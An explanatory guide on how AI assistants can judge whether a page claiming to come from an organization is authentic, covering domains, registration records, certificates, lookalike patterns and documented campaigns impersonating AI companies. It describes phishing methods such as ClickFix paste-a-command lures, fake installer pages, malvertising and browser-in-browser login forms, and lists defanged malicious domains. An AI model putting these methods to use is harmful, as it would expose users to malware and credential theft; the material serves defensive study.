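# How AI assistants should judge whether an organization's web page is authentic

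## What does it mean for a web page to be authentic?

A web page is authentic if the organization it claims to come from published it or authorized someone else to publish it. A page that falsely presents itself as the organization's own is an impostor page. People sometimes ask AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to tell the two apart, for example by pasting in an announcement and asking whether Anthropic really made it. Often they just want a summary of, say, a pricing page, but the assistant still has to judge whether the page is authentic, because it must choose between writing "OpenAI charges" and "a page with OpenAI's name on it gives the price as".

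Archivists faced the same problem with paper long before the web. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines *authenticity* as the quality of being genuine, not counterfeit, and free from tampering. According to the entry, people usually infer it from a record's form, content and context. The entry also cites the information scholar Clifford Lynch's point that tests of authenticity deal with a specific claim, such as whether a named person wrote a document, and cannot answer the open question of who wrote it. "Is this page real?" is therefore too vague to check, but evidence can support or undermine the claim that Anthropic published the page.

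### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a page is authentic may want to know who controls its address, who wrote its content, or whether the content is true. People rarely separate these questions on a company's home page, because the company usually controls the address, wrote the content, and describes itself accurately. But a page at a company's address can also contain text that someone else wrote or claims that are false. This section uses an invented company, Marlow Labs, with a website at marlowlabs.example, to illustrate these differences.

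An organization can control a web address without having written everything published there. Suppose Marlow Labs runs a customer forum at forum.marlowlabs.example, and a customer posts a message headed "Official notice" saying that the free plan ends on Friday. An assistant that looked only at the address would wrongly attribute the message to the company. AI companies also host pages for other people. OpenAI, for example, describes a ChatGPT feature called Sites, with which its model GPT-6 Astra can build, host and share websites.

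Suppose a company called Marlow Labs hires a ticketing firm for its annual conference. Marlow's staff write the sign-up page, and the firm publishes it on the firm's own domain, summit-tickets.example. The page is authentic because the company authorized it, even though nothing in the address connects it to Marlow Labs.

An authentic page can contain false information. For example, a product page on marlowlabs.example might give the company's model the top score on a well-known test because an employee copied the wrong column of a spreadsheet. An impostor's page can also contain true information, such as an accurate copy of Marlow's price list with a fake login form under it.

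The Society of American Archivists notes that authenticity alone does not make a record's content reliable. Its entry also shows why the word is ambiguous. Luciana Duranti, a scholar of archives, distinguished documents that a public authority has guaranteed (legally authentic), documents that the competent person drew up and signed in the customary way (diplomatically authentic), and documents that attest to events that really happened (historically authentic). People still use all three senses in everyday speech, and the historical sense means truth. For web pages, it is better to leave truth out of the definition. A surprising statement gives an assistant some reason to doubt the statement, but much less reason to doubt that the company published it, since companies often publish surprising and mistaken things.

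### How a page gets its address

A domain is a name, such as example.com, that people use to find a website. The last part, here .com, is the top-level domain. *Domain Name Industry*, from ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's naming system, describes the businesses that manage these names. A registry keeps the list of all names under a top-level domain. A registrar takes applications for new names, and the person or organization that applies is the registrant. More than a thousand registrars are accredited, and they will generally sell an unclaimed name to whoever asks first.

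ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* points out that registering a domain name does not create a website. The registrant still needs a web host to supply the server that stores the pages, and someone to manage the settings that point the name to that server. Four or five businesses may be involved in running a single page. An assistant that investigates the page may find all their names, although most of those businesses had no part in writing it.

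The registrable domain is the part of a web address that someone registers and controls. In login.example.com, it is example.com, and "login" is a subdomain. Registrants can create subdomains and, as ICANN notes, hand them over to others. They can choose a subdomain's name without permission, so a famous name there doesn't prove that the page belongs to that company. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026), a study of how well language models know which domains belong to which companies, gives the example google.evil.com. Whoever holds evil.com, not Google, controls that address.

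A page can be authentic even if its address looks odd. Many lookalike domains, which resemble an organization's name or address, belong to fraudsters, but companies also buy them as defensive registrations, to keep others from using them. Google owns google2.com and google-web.com, according to Mashood and Nabeel. They add that companies register new domains for products, campaigns and regional services and acquire others when they buy a business, and that no single public registry lists every domain a company owns.

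One common kind of technical evidence is a domain's registration record, the public data on its registrar, its registrant and the relevant dates. People used to look it up through a service called WHOIS. For generic domains such as .com, ICANN (2025) made a newer system, RDAP, the definitive source from 28 January 2025, though people still use the name WHOIS. The record may not name the registrant, because privacy services let people register a domain without displaying their contact details.

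A certificate is a file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to a domain and confirm that it has reached that domain. Let's Encrypt (2015), an organization that issues certificates, explained that the basic kind ties a cryptographic key to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it". Someone who registers marlow-labs.example, with a hyphen, can get a valid certificate for it.

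Many impostor pages are used for phishing. The US standards agency NIST defines phishing as an attempt to acquire sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through a fraudulent email or website whose author poses as a legitimate business or reputable person. An impostor page can also do harm without asking for data, as when a fake press release moves a share price or journalists repeat a fake policy statement.

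### Pages that are neither authentic nor impostors

Many web pages that carry a company's name come from neither the company nor a fraudster. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has long experience with such pages. It designed the procedure trademark owners use to recover domains that others registered in bad faith, and it has handled more than 80,000 cases. Its summary of the decisions starts from the principle that using a trademark in a domain is not fair if it falsely suggests affiliation with the owner.

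The expert panels that decide these cases look first at the domain name. A name like trademark-usa.com or buy-trademark.com tends to suggest that the trademark owner is affiliated with the site, while trademarksucks.com suggests the opposite. Many names are less clear, and for those the panels look at the website. Similar names can lead to different results. One panel let the holder keep azimoreview.com, and another ordered the transfer of moureview.com to the trademark owner.

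WIPO reports that panels reviewing criticism sites consider whether the criticism is genuine or a pretext, not whether it is accurate. They accept fan sites that are active, genuine and clearly distinct from anything official. Samsung lost a fan-site case over samsunghub.com in 2013. World IP Review's *Samsung stung by fan site in UDRP case* reports that the panellist dismissed the complaint even though the site ran Google advertisements alongside Samsung news. Parody can also count as fair use if it does not mislead people about its source.

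Resellers and repair shops have to meet four conditions, known as the Oki Data test after the case that set them. They must actually offer the goods or services, use the site to sell only the trademarked ones, accurately and prominently disclose their relationship with the trademark owner, and not buy up all the domains that reflect the trademark.

These rulings determine who may keep a domain, not whether a page deceives anyone. Panels tend to take away a domain identical to a trademark even when a sincere critic or fan runs it, because the address alone could mislead. But if the page's first line said that a fan wrote it, an assistant that had read that line would be wrong to call the page an impostor. One factor that WIPO panels weigh is more useful to an assistant than the rulings themselves, namely whether visitors can readily tell that the company does not run the site.

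An archived copy can contain an organization's text at an address the organization doesn't control. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds a copy of WIPO's *Terms of Use* captured in November 2021. The copy's address starts with the archive's domain, followed by the time of capture and WIPO's original address. The archive controls that address, but WIPO wrote the text, which may have changed since. An assistant that compared only the registrable domain with WIPO's would wrongly conclude that the text isn't WIPO's. Accepting any address that contains WIPO's would also be a mistake, because anyone can add WIPO's address to the end of their own.

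News reports are the easiest to classify. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has OpenAI's name in its title and describes an OpenAI product, but it is presented as an analyst firm's account. An assistant can cite it for what the firm reported but should not attribute the firm's wording to OpenAI.

### What an assistant has to go on

The evidence an assistant has varies between conversations, even with the same model. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all current Claude models accept text and images, but an administrator can disable web search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists web search as a tool, separate from the model. Without such tools, an assistant has only the user's message and what it retained from training.

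**Pasted text with no address** gives the least evidence of who published it. The words could come from the company's site or an impostor's copy of it, or the user could have written them. If the assistant can search, it may find the passage on the company's site, which shows that the company wrote the words but not where the user saw them. Failing to find it proves little. Links inside the text do not help much either, because an impostor can link to the real company.

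An address alone is in some ways better evidence than a whole page of text. If the assistant reliably knows that the registrable domain is the company's, then the company controls the address, barring a break-in or a copying error. The assistant still does not know whether a page exists there or what it contains. If the domain is unfamiliar, the address could belong to a fraud, a fan site, a defensive registration or a product launched last month.

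When an assistant fetches a page, it sees what text that address returned at that time, so it can rule out that the user made the text up. But a customer may have written the text on a company forum, and servers can send different content to different visitors. A failed fetch is weak evidence against authenticity because many authentic sites block automated visitors or require a login.

**A screenshot** shows how a page looked on a screen, or how somebody edited it to look. If the picture includes the address bar, the assistant can read the address, but pictures are easy to alter. The page's design deserves hardly any weight, though models have given it some. *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection* (2025), which tested models that are now old, includes an example in which a model noted that a car-electronics site looked professional and that the screenshot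 matched the page's code. The model counted the match in favour of authenticity, although a careful copy would match its own code just as well.

Search results let an assistant check a page against what other people have published. If established news outlets and the company's known accounts all link to the same domain, that is a good provenance signal, meaning evidence about who published a page. Simply appearing in the results is a poor signal, since search engines index impostors and sell advertising space above the results. A page's absence from the results doesn't rule much out either, because a page published that morning may not be indexed yet.

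Besides whatever the user supplies, a model draws on what it learned in training. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, but the date is not exact. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses the term for the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and gives February 2025 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the same model's training data ran until July 2025. The model has seen some material from the months in between but missed a good deal.

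Companies also release models some time after their training cutoff, and people keep using them for months or years. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September. The model's training data therefore does not include the page announcing it, and without a search tool it could not recognize that page or any product, price or domain that appeared over the summer.

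### False clearance and false alarm

An assistant makes a false clearance when it judges an impostor page to be authentic. The user may then type a password into a thief's form, install malicious software, or repeat an invented statement as if it came from the company. Defrauded customers blame the company, or the company has to deny things it never said.

A false alarm is the opposite mistake, judging an authentic page to be an impostor. Mashood and Nabeel, who call it a false positive, argue that defenders have paid too little attention to it. They write that when a security system flags a company's own domain, it cuts users off from a legitimate service, erodes trust in the tool, harms the company's reputation, and can expose the defender to legal risk. They have automatic blocking in mind. A chat assistant usually only gives advice, which the user can ignore, but wrong advice can still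 do harm. A user who is told that a genuine security notice is a scam may leave an account open to attack. If told that a real announcement is a forgery, the user may accuse the company, or whoever passed it on, of faking it.

An assistant that called every page fake would never clear a fake one, but it would reject every genuine one, and an assistant that believed every page would make the opposite error. How much doubt is reasonable depends partly on what the user is about to do. Wrongly clearing a page does far more harm when the user is about to enter a card number than when they are about to quote a release date. Telling a user to reach the login page through the company's main site causes almost no inconvenience, even if the original link was genuine.

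## How are AI companies impersonated online?

Like other fraudsters, some people who impersonate AI companies try to install malware (malicious software) on a visitor's computer, and others try to get passwords, subscription fees or savings. Malware dominates the best-defined set of cases. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers a year of incidents, up to 29 June 2026, among customers whose systems the security company Sophos monitors. Its analysts had tagged 86 incidents as involving AI. They confirmed 34 of these as attacks and added four from other investigations. Of the 38, 30 involved imitations of AI software, and 26 used Claude's name. The 52 other tagged incidents were false leads. In 25 of them, a security system had reacted to a developer's harmless AI tools, and in the other 27, an AI keyword had appeared incidentally. Sophos finds attacks mostly by what happens on customers' machines,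 so its figures probably miss many frauds that leave no malware behind.

### Fake downloads

On 28 May, Malwarebytes' *Fake ChatGPT download site infects Windows and Mac users with malware* (2026) described a copy of the page where OpenAI offers ChatGPT's desktop app. The fake page, at openew[.]app (security researchers bracket the dots in a dangerous address so that nobody opens it by accident), had the same branding and wording, and buttons for Windows and Mac. Both buttons delivered malware, which on a Mac stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

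Little on the page would have shown that it was fake. The English was good, there were no aggressive pop-ups, and the browser showed a padlock because every .app address has to use an encrypted connection. Only nine of 69 antivirus engines flagged the Windows file when Malwarebytes checked, so a clean scan would have been weak evidence that the file was safe. The address was the best clue, but only for someone who knew OpenAI's real one. It contains neither "openai" nor "chatgpt", so a filter that looks for famous names in unfamiliar addresses would have missed it.

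Malwarebytes did not establish how people found the site, but it lists search ads, manipulated search results, YouTube spam and links in chat groups as possible routes. It says the operators chose an AI brand because most people already know where to get Chrome or Photoshop, whereas many are installing an AI product for the first time and rely on a search engine to find the page. When one name stops attracting clicks, the operators can put another on the same site.

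In April 2026 the South Korean security company AhnLab reported fake download pages for Claude's desktop app. *Fake Claude Download Sites Spreading Malware* describes a page with the slogan "Bring Claude to your Desktop" and a button for each operating system. Clicking a button opened a pop-up with instructions to copy a command and paste it into the computer, supposedly to begin the download. Researchers call this trick ClickFix. The attacker's page shows a fake error, security check or set of instructions to get users to run a harmful command themselves.

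That pop-up included an instruction to paste a command, which should have been a warning sign for a desktop app. The same sign is useless for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, because Anthropic and the makers of many other programming tools do tell people to install their software that way.

Attackers took advantage of this in the InstallFix campaign, which the browser security company Push Security made public on 6 March 2026, according to Cohen (2026). Push Security's *InstallFix* describes near-perfect copies of Anthropic's installation page, including its layout, branding and sidebar. The only important difference was that the commands on the copies fetched a program that steals passwords, while Anthropic's command fetches the installer from claude.ai. On some of the copies, clicking anything else took visitors to the real site, where they could carry on without noticing anything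 wrong. By 16 March, Push had found more copies, including some of NotebookLM, a Google research tool.

A careful reader could have caught these pages by checking either the address in the browser or the address inside the command. Some of the page addresses used Claude's name, such as claude-code-macos[.]com, and others were gibberish, such as hgjbulk[.]pages[.]dev. Several were subdomains that customers had set up on legitimate hosting services, such as claude-code-install[.]squarespace[.]com. One of the commands pointed to claude[.]update-version[.]com, which is a subdomain of update-version[.]com.

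Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* reports on another set of fake Claude Code pages, found by the security firm Cyderes, whose targets included non-programmers such as small business owners and teachers. These people may never have seen a genuine installation command to compare with a fake one.

### The role of search advertising

Push found that the InstallFix pages reached people only through Google Ads. The attackers bought sponsored results for searches such as "Claude Code install", which appeared above Anthropic's own documentation. The address shown in the ad looked plausible. Search engines tend to leave subdomains out of the addresses they display, according to Push, so a searcher may see less of the address than the browser would show after a click.

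Other investigators also describe attackers using search ads. The fake pages AhnLab found came up first on Google for "claude app" and "claude desktop", and the company believes the attackers used Google Ads to put them there. Graphika's *Malicious Commands* reports Google ads for fake installers of both Claude Code and ChatGPT. *Warning for Mac users*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, describes sponsored results for "claude code mac install". ThreatBook's *Phishing With Google Ads and Fake AI Docs* attributes fake installation pages for several AI products to one organized group, which used three other channels besides Google ads. Some of these reports may well describe the same attackers, so they are better evidence that the method is common than of the number of campaigns.

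Google does remove such ads. When 404 Media asked about one for *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*, a Google spokesperson said the company had taken it down and suspended the account. Google says it uses AI tools and human reviewers, and catches the vast majority of these ads before they run. Even if it does, many may still reach users.

Attackers can target ads by location or type of device. In a campaign that used the names of at least six brands, including Claude and Perplexity, 67.2% of the confirmed victims were in the Asia-Pacific region, which Trend Micro's *Claude.ai Shared Chat Abused in Malvertising* describes as a sign of deliberate targeting. Someone in another country who repeats a victim's search may therefore never see the ad, which does not mean the victim imagined it. The campaign's ads used conversations that outsiders had shared on claude.ai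 itself, so checking the domain cannot reveal this kind of attack.

Push also reports that search engines led people to four in five of the ClickFix pages it intercepts, through unpaid results as well as ads. Cyderes, for instance, traced its victims to search results that the attackers had manipulated. Pillar Security's *AI Coding Tools Under Fire* reports that attackers put fake copies of OpenClaw, an AI agent, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that Bing's AI-generated search results recommended them, so the attackers did not have to buy an ad. An assistant with a search tool could pass on an impostor's page in the same way. It could also send users to an address that it made up, and SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports that criminals have begun to register such addresses.

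### Mistyped addresses

Some people reach a malicious page by mistyping a web address. On 12 November 2026, Island, a company that sells a browser for businesses, published a study of 186 lookalike domains for 27 AI brands. The Hacker News' *186 Fake AI Domains Redirect Users to ClickFix Lures, Browser Malware* (2026) lists cluade[.]ai, chatlgpt[.]com and deepceek[.]com as examples. ChatGPT had the most lookalikes (25), followed by Claude (18) and DeepSeek (16), according to Digital Matters' *TypoPrompting* (2026).

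Island documented three kinds of harm. The address cloude[.]ai could lead Windows users to a fake security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, with instructions to paste a command. Eight other misspelled addresses led to fake "Security Check" pages that offered an app called Net Guard, which interferes with the user's browser. The address preplexity[.]ai led visitors to a browser extension that diverts their searches. That family of extensions had 16 listings in Google's Chrome Web Store and 972,000 declared users, though many of those users may have found the extensions another way.

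Few of these pages needed to look like the AI company's own. Visitors arrived through the misspelled name and then saw a check or download that looked unrelated to the company. The misspelling would have revealed the pages as fake, and so would the request to paste a command into Windows, which no genuine website check requires. The age of the domain would not have helped, because someone had registered cloude[.]ai, cluade[.]ai and caude[.]ai on 13 July 2023, more than three years before Island's report.

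Most visitors to these domains see a parked page, a placeholder that typically carries only advertising links. An automated system chooses where to send each visitor based on their location, operating system and browser. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a researcher at the security company Infoblox as saying that visitors who seem not worth attacking may be sent to a decoy such as Amazon's home page. An assistant that fetches a mistyped address from a data centre could easily be treated as one of these visitors, so a harmless result is poor evidence that the user saw a harmless page.

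A listing in an official store does not prove who made a piece of software either. Microsoft (2026) examined an extension that posed as a Perplexity product and sent users' searches through perplexity-ai[.]online, rather than Perplexity's own domain, perplexity.ai. Four Sophos customers had installed a fake Perplexity extension that used the same fake domain. Its Chrome Web Store page showed 10,000 installations and an average of 4.7 stars from 67 reviews.

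### Stolen logins

Other impostor pages collect passwords directly. *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (Abdullahi, 7 October 2026) describes sites that used the names of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Muse to steal logins and one-time codes for advertising accounts. The sites used a known trick in which a web page draws a fake browser window with an address bar that can show any address the attacker chooses. The real address is in the outer window, so a screenshot that shows only the inner one could fool an assistant as easily as a person.

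Attackers can resell stolen advertising accounts or use them to run more malicious ads. Push notes that they spend the account owners' budgets on these ads, so accounts stolen through one impostor page can help pay to advertise another.

Criminals also use AI names to steal other logins. Microsoft reported on 8 June 2026 that criminals were using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot in urgent account warnings and fake payment pages. VPNCentral's *Hackers are using ChatGPT, Claude, and DeepSeek brands to steal credentials* stresses that the campaigns do not show a breach of the AI services. Sophos also saw campaigns that used OpenAI's name to steal logins. In another case it reported, a fake shared document from Copilot led to a page that intercepted the victim's login.

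### Subscriptions of doubtful value

On 21 September 2026, Malwarebytes exposed more than 100 subscription sites. Dasic (2026), in *安価なツールキットを使って2,000ドルのAIサブスクリプションを販売する偽サイト*, explains that they had polished product pages and sent visitors to Google's genuine sign-in page, then to a list of paid plans. The sites had no malware or fake password forms. One presented itself as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than three weeks earlier, and charged $89, $169 or $249 a month. Others used the names of the video editor DaVinci Resolve and of Omegle, a chat service that closed in 2023.

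The sign-in page's address belonged to Google, which showed that Google was handling the login but not who was selling the subscription. Google's consent screen was more informative because it lists a contact for the developer. On several of the sites, the contact was a free webmail address, which would be odd for an established company.

Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, also notes that the sites usually gave no company name or business address. The operators built all of them with a legitimate $249 kit for creating online services, and some had not finished replacing its sample text. One site still had the word "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan, and others displayed testimonials written for the kit's demonstration page. Malwarebytes found no way to try the products before paying, but this is weaker evidence of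 a scam because, as the company acknowledges, many honest services also charge in advance.

An assistant with an earlier knowledge cutoff might call the GPT-6 Astra site fake because it had never heard of the product. The site is fake, but the same reasoning would lead the assistant to call OpenAI's own announcement fake too.

The "more than 100" sites share files and have closely related developer email addresses, from which Malwarebytes infers a single operator or a closely connected group. Some of the sites used invented brand names, so they did not impersonate anyone, though they may still have cheated their customers.

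### Investment fraud and false announcements

The clearest cases of investment fraud in an AI company's name are older. *The AI Gold Rush* (Freeborough, 2024) describes several that Netcraft, a company that gets fraudulent sites taken down, had found by April 2024. One site posed as a ChatGPT trading platform and showed a crude fake video of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It claimed more than a million registered users, although its domain was only eight days old. Another site, in French, offered early access to shares in an OpenAI stock-market launch that was not taking place. It promised growth of over 150% and asked for the visitor's name, email address and phone number. Netcraft also found advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for supposed ChatGPT trading robots.

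Many investment frauds mention AI without naming an AI company. TechRadar's *A foundational block of modern cybercrime* reports on a network of 15,000 fraudulent websites with slogans such as "Smart AI Trading Technology". The slogan is not evidence that the sites impersonated OpenAI or Anthropic.

The fake share offer gave investors made-up news about OpenAI, and attackers have invented product news as well. Mimecast's *AI Brand Impersonation Targets Meta Business Accounts Through Malicious Mobile Apps* describes emails sent to people who manage advertising on social media. The emails had the subject line "ChatGPT has invited you to test OpenAI Advertising" and led to fraudulent apps in Apple's App Store. A recipient could have looked for the test programme on OpenAI's site. Not finding it there would have been a reason for caution, but not proof of fraud, because companies do run tests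 by private invitation.

In both cases the false news was meant to get something from the reader. A hoax or satire may not be meant to get anything, and a security company looking for malware and stolen passwords would have little reason to record it. Such reports therefore can't show how common hoaxes and satire in a lab's name are, and they are also a poor guide to fake job offers.

### What the counts include

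The largest recent figure comes from BforeAI, which sells early warning of malicious domains. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) counts 3,188 domains between 1 April and 15 May 2026, around the time Anthropic announced its model Mythos and released it to a limited set of companies. BforeAI believes people created these domains to exploit the names Claude and Mythos, but it did not confirm that all of them were used in attacks. About 2,300 of the domain names contain "claude" without "mythos", about 500 contain "mythos" without "claude", and about 96 contain both.

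Some of the sites were clearly impostors. One, mythos-ai[.]net, called itself "Mythos by Anthropic" and invited visitors to request access. BforeAI worries that companies will give details of their own systems to supposed security scanners like this one. But its examples also include bannedbyanthropic[.]com, which presents itself as a community archive of account bans, and shops that openly resell Claude accounts. Another example, earnwithclaude[.]com, was still under construction. BforeAI suggests that the archive could be used to harvest people's details, but this is a guess about its owners' plans. It also concedes that some of the security-themed names could plausibly belong to genuine businesses. "Mythos" is an ordinary Greek word, and a count based on names would include any domains that Anthropic had registered defensively.

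Island's 186 domains are a narrower set, but not all of them are confirmed attacks either. Jungco (2026), in *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks*, says that some led to harmful pages. The fake security check that Island found at cloude[.]ai also served a separate list of 211 addresses, but that list included lookalikes of banks and insurers, so it makes no sense to add the two numbers together.

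Estimates of how many domains impersonate an AI company depend heavily on whether they count every related domain or only those judged malicious. In 2023 the security company Check Point examined 13,296 new domains related to ChatGPT or OpenAI and classed 1 in 25, or around 530, as malicious or potentially malicious. The share may be quite different now, and because the category includes "potentially malicious" domains, the count could be too high or too low.

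Sultan (2026), in *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms*, reports that ANY.RUN, which runs a service for safely opening suspicious files and links, analysed 1,258 submissions related to fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides. Several submissions may concern the same site, and a submission does not mean that anyone fell for it. CircleID's *From Hitting Connect to Getting Fake AI Ads* started from one phishing campaign that impersonated AI brands and found signs that 44 of the domains involved had been registered for malicious purposes.

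Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell protection against the threats they count, which gives them a commercial reason to define a threat broadly. BforeAI's report is the clearest example. These companies also see attacks that nobody else does, and their individual cases are more reliable than their totals because the reports usually give addresses and screenshots that competitors can check. The totals don't show what share of the pages people bring to an AI assistant are impostors. Those pages include suspicious downloads but also many ordinary announcements and price lists, so a model that learned about the web mainly from security reports would greatly overestimate how many of them are fake.

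## What do the address, the registration record and the certificate show?

An assistant can examine an address without any tools, so it makes sense to start there. Looking up the registration record or the certificate takes an internet connection, and neither helps if the assistant looks up the wrong domain. Fraudsters often write addresses to make people mistake another part for the domain.

### Finding the registrable domain

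The most general part of a domain name is on the right, so an assistant has to read from that end. To isolate the server name, it first removes "https://" and everything from the next slash, question mark or hash sign onward. If an @ sign is left, it removes that and everything before it, because browsers treat the text before the @ as a user name. Then it finds the ending, such as .com, and keeps one more part to the left.

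Suppose again that Marlow Labs owns marlowlabs.example. (Internet standards reserve the ending .example and the domain example.net for illustrations.)

- `https://support.marlowlabs.example/billing` has the server name support.marlowlabs.example. The registrable domain is marlowlabs.example, so Marlow Labs controls the address.
- `https://marlowlabs.example.account-check.example/login` starts with Marlow's complete domain, but the registrable domain is account-check.example. Whoever holds that domain chose the words in front of it.
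- `https://marlowlabs.example@www.example.net/marlowlabs.example/login` contains Marlow's domain twice. The first is only a user name and the second is only a folder, and the registrable domain is example.net.

Some endings have two parts, such as .co.uk, under which British companies can register names. A program that always kept the last two parts of an address would return "co.uk" for all of them and treat thousands of companies as one owner. *Shielding Brands* (Benjamin, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), a study of how companies protect their names, avoids this by using the Public Suffix List, a public file of such endings, to extract domain.co.uk from product.domain.co.uk.

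The Public Suffix List also includes the domains of some hosting services that give each customer a subdomain. One is pages.dev, where attackers put the fake Claude Code page hgjbulk[.]pages[.]dev. An assistant that shortened this address to pages.dev would learn only that Cloudflare hosts the page, and Cloudflare also hosts many honest sites.

In an email or chat, the address a link displays may differ from the one it opens. If the assistant can see the actual destination, it should examine that.

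The address is the strongest of the technical checks if the assistant already knows that the registrable domain belongs to the company. Even then, someone may have broken into the site. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study for ICANN of how phishers choose domains, cites a count of over 1.1 million domains that blocklists added between May 2022 and April 2023. Criminals had registered about 725,000 of them, and many of the others were probably ordinary sites they had broken into or services they had misused.

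A company can also lose control of a single subdomain. If it stops using an outside service but forgets to delete the subdomain that points to it, a stranger may be able to claim the company's old place on the service and publish pages at the company's address.

### Lookalike patterns

When an assistant doesn't recognize the registrable domain, it can compare it with the company's known name. Most lookalikes follow one of five patterns.

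**Misspelling** means adding, dropping, repeating, replacing or swapping letters. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of dacebook[.]com, which catches people who hit the key next to F. The domain calude[.]ai swaps two letters of Claude's address.

Phishers can put **added words** before or after a company's name, as in login-facebook[.]com. Benjamin and colleagues used a list of 179 words that phishers commonly add, such as "secure", "login" and "support". *Claude phishing domains*, a daily list of possible threats, includes anthropic-hr[.]com, anthropic-gift[.]com and fable-anthropic[.]com among new domains from late November 2026. Registrars seldom block such names. When Nosyk and colleagues tried to add office365-my-account and facebook-login-page to shopping carts at registrars that phishers use, only two refused.

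A brand name used as a subdomain, as in google.evil.com, is the easiest pattern to detect, because someone reading the address from the right reaches evil.com before the brand name.

**A changed ending** keeps the organization's name but replaces what comes after it, as in anthropic[.]website. ICANN had approved 1,241 new endings by November 2023, including .top and .paris, and few companies would pay to register their name under all of them.

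**Lookalike letters** are characters that resemble the right ones. In capital0ne.com, a zero replaces the O, and most readers wouldn't notice a Greek O in google.com. Software can display a name with foreign letters in an encoded form that starts with "xn--", which makes the substitution obvious. Not every ending allows such letters. For .ai, WIPO lists only basic letters, digits and hyphens, so somebody imitating claude.ai would have to use something like a 1 for the L.

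A name that fits one of these patterns suggests that somebody had the company in mind, but you can't tell from the name who registered it or why. An unhappy customer of United Airlines registered untied[.]com to publish complaints, and the airline has fought a long legal battle over it. Sometimes the resemblance is an accident. Five of the 31 domains that *Claude phishing domains* listed for the week to 28 November 2026 were just the words "philanthropic" or "misanthropic" with various endings. Others, such as dearanthropic[.]com and keepourworkanthropic[.]org, sound more like open letters or petitions than phishing sites.

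The patterns also differ in how often the company itself owns the domain. In *The Guardians of Name Street*, Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues (2025) generated 146 million variations on the domains of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and found that about 403,000 were registered. They could tie 38% of the registered names with a changed ending to the company, but only about 2% of the misspellings. An unfamiliar ending is therefore much weaker evidence of an impostor than a misspelled name.

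The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers counted a domain only if public data linked it to the company. The remaining domains aren't all hostile. About a fifth of the companies have names of four characters or fewer, and a variation on a name that short may well be another business's real name. The study left out domains that add words to a company's name, because the possible additions are unlimited.

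### Looking up the registration record

If the domain name doesn't show whether the page is authentic, the assistant can look up the domain's registration record. Language models judge ownership far better with this record than from memory. The old lookup system, WHOIS, returns plain text whose layout varies. Its replacement, RDAP, uses an encrypted connection and returns labelled fields, which software can read more reliably.

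*The current state of RDAP* (2026), published on the Internet Engineering Task Force's site, reports that most generic endings no longer had to offer WHOIS after 28 January 2025, and that 374 of them had stopped by September. A tool that still relies on WHOIS may therefore get no answer about an ordinary domain, and an assistant could wrongly conclude that the domain is unregistered or suspicious. ICANN's free Lookup service, which uses RDAP, is the better source for generic endings.

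Country endings follow their own rules. No common rule requires them to offer RDAP, and about 60% did so by early 2026. IANA's *ai*, an entry in the official list of endings, lists the government of Anguilla, a Caribbean territory, as the manager of .ai. Many people think .ai is a generic ending meaning "artificial intelligence", and anyone may register a .ai name.

Before January 2025, the public records for .ai domains did not include a creation or expiry date. Domain Name Wire's *Identity Digital is now managing .ai domains* (2025) reports that the dates appeared when a new company took over .ai's technical operations. An assistant working from older advice might not look for them. Records for Australia's .au domains are more informative about ownership. auDA, which runs .au, says the public can see which legal entity holds a domain and whether that entity is eligible to hold one.

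### Registrar, registrant and name servers

**The registrar** is sometimes evidence of what kind of customer holds the domain. A few registrars, such as MarkMonitor and CSC, work mainly for large companies and defensively register lookalike domains on their behalf. In the Fortune 500 study, registrars that advertise brand protection handled 99% of the defensive registrations. So a lookalike registered through MarkMonitor is more likely to belong to a company than to a phisher, although the registrar's name doesn't show which company.

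A mass-market registrar is much less informative, because sellers with millions of customers serve both legitimate companies and phishers. *Domain Registrars Used by Top AI Companies* lists Anthropic's main domain at MarkMonitor, but it lists Character.ai at GoDaddy and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, at Namecheap. The 14,474 phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied included 832 .com names from GoDaddy and 479 from Namecheap.

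The registrant field, which people most want to read, is often empty. ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires registrars to collect the registrant's name, address, phone number and email address. Registrars must hide the name, street and phone number from the public where privacy law requires it, and may choose to hide them where it doesn't. The registrant's country stays visible. Registrars may publish an organization's name if the registrant agrees.

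Registrars apply these rules differently. CSC's *ICANN Registration Data Policy update* warns customers that it will publish the organization's name even if they used to hide their data. OpenSRS's *ICANN RDP changes* says that OpenSRS, which supplies domains to other sellers, hides the name unless the customer asks otherwise. A missing name may therefore just reflect the registrar's default. People with a legitimate interest, such as police officers and trademark lawyers, can request the hidden data, but an assistant in the middle of a chat can't wait for the reply.

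A privacy service puts its own details in the registration record instead of the customer's. Phishers could have used one for free on 96.6% of the domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied. Honest registrants are offered them for free too, and large companies also use them. When Anthropic bought claude.com, the record listed DNStination, MarkMonitor's privacy service. An assistant that treated the use of a privacy service as a warning sign would have distrusted a real Anthropic domain.

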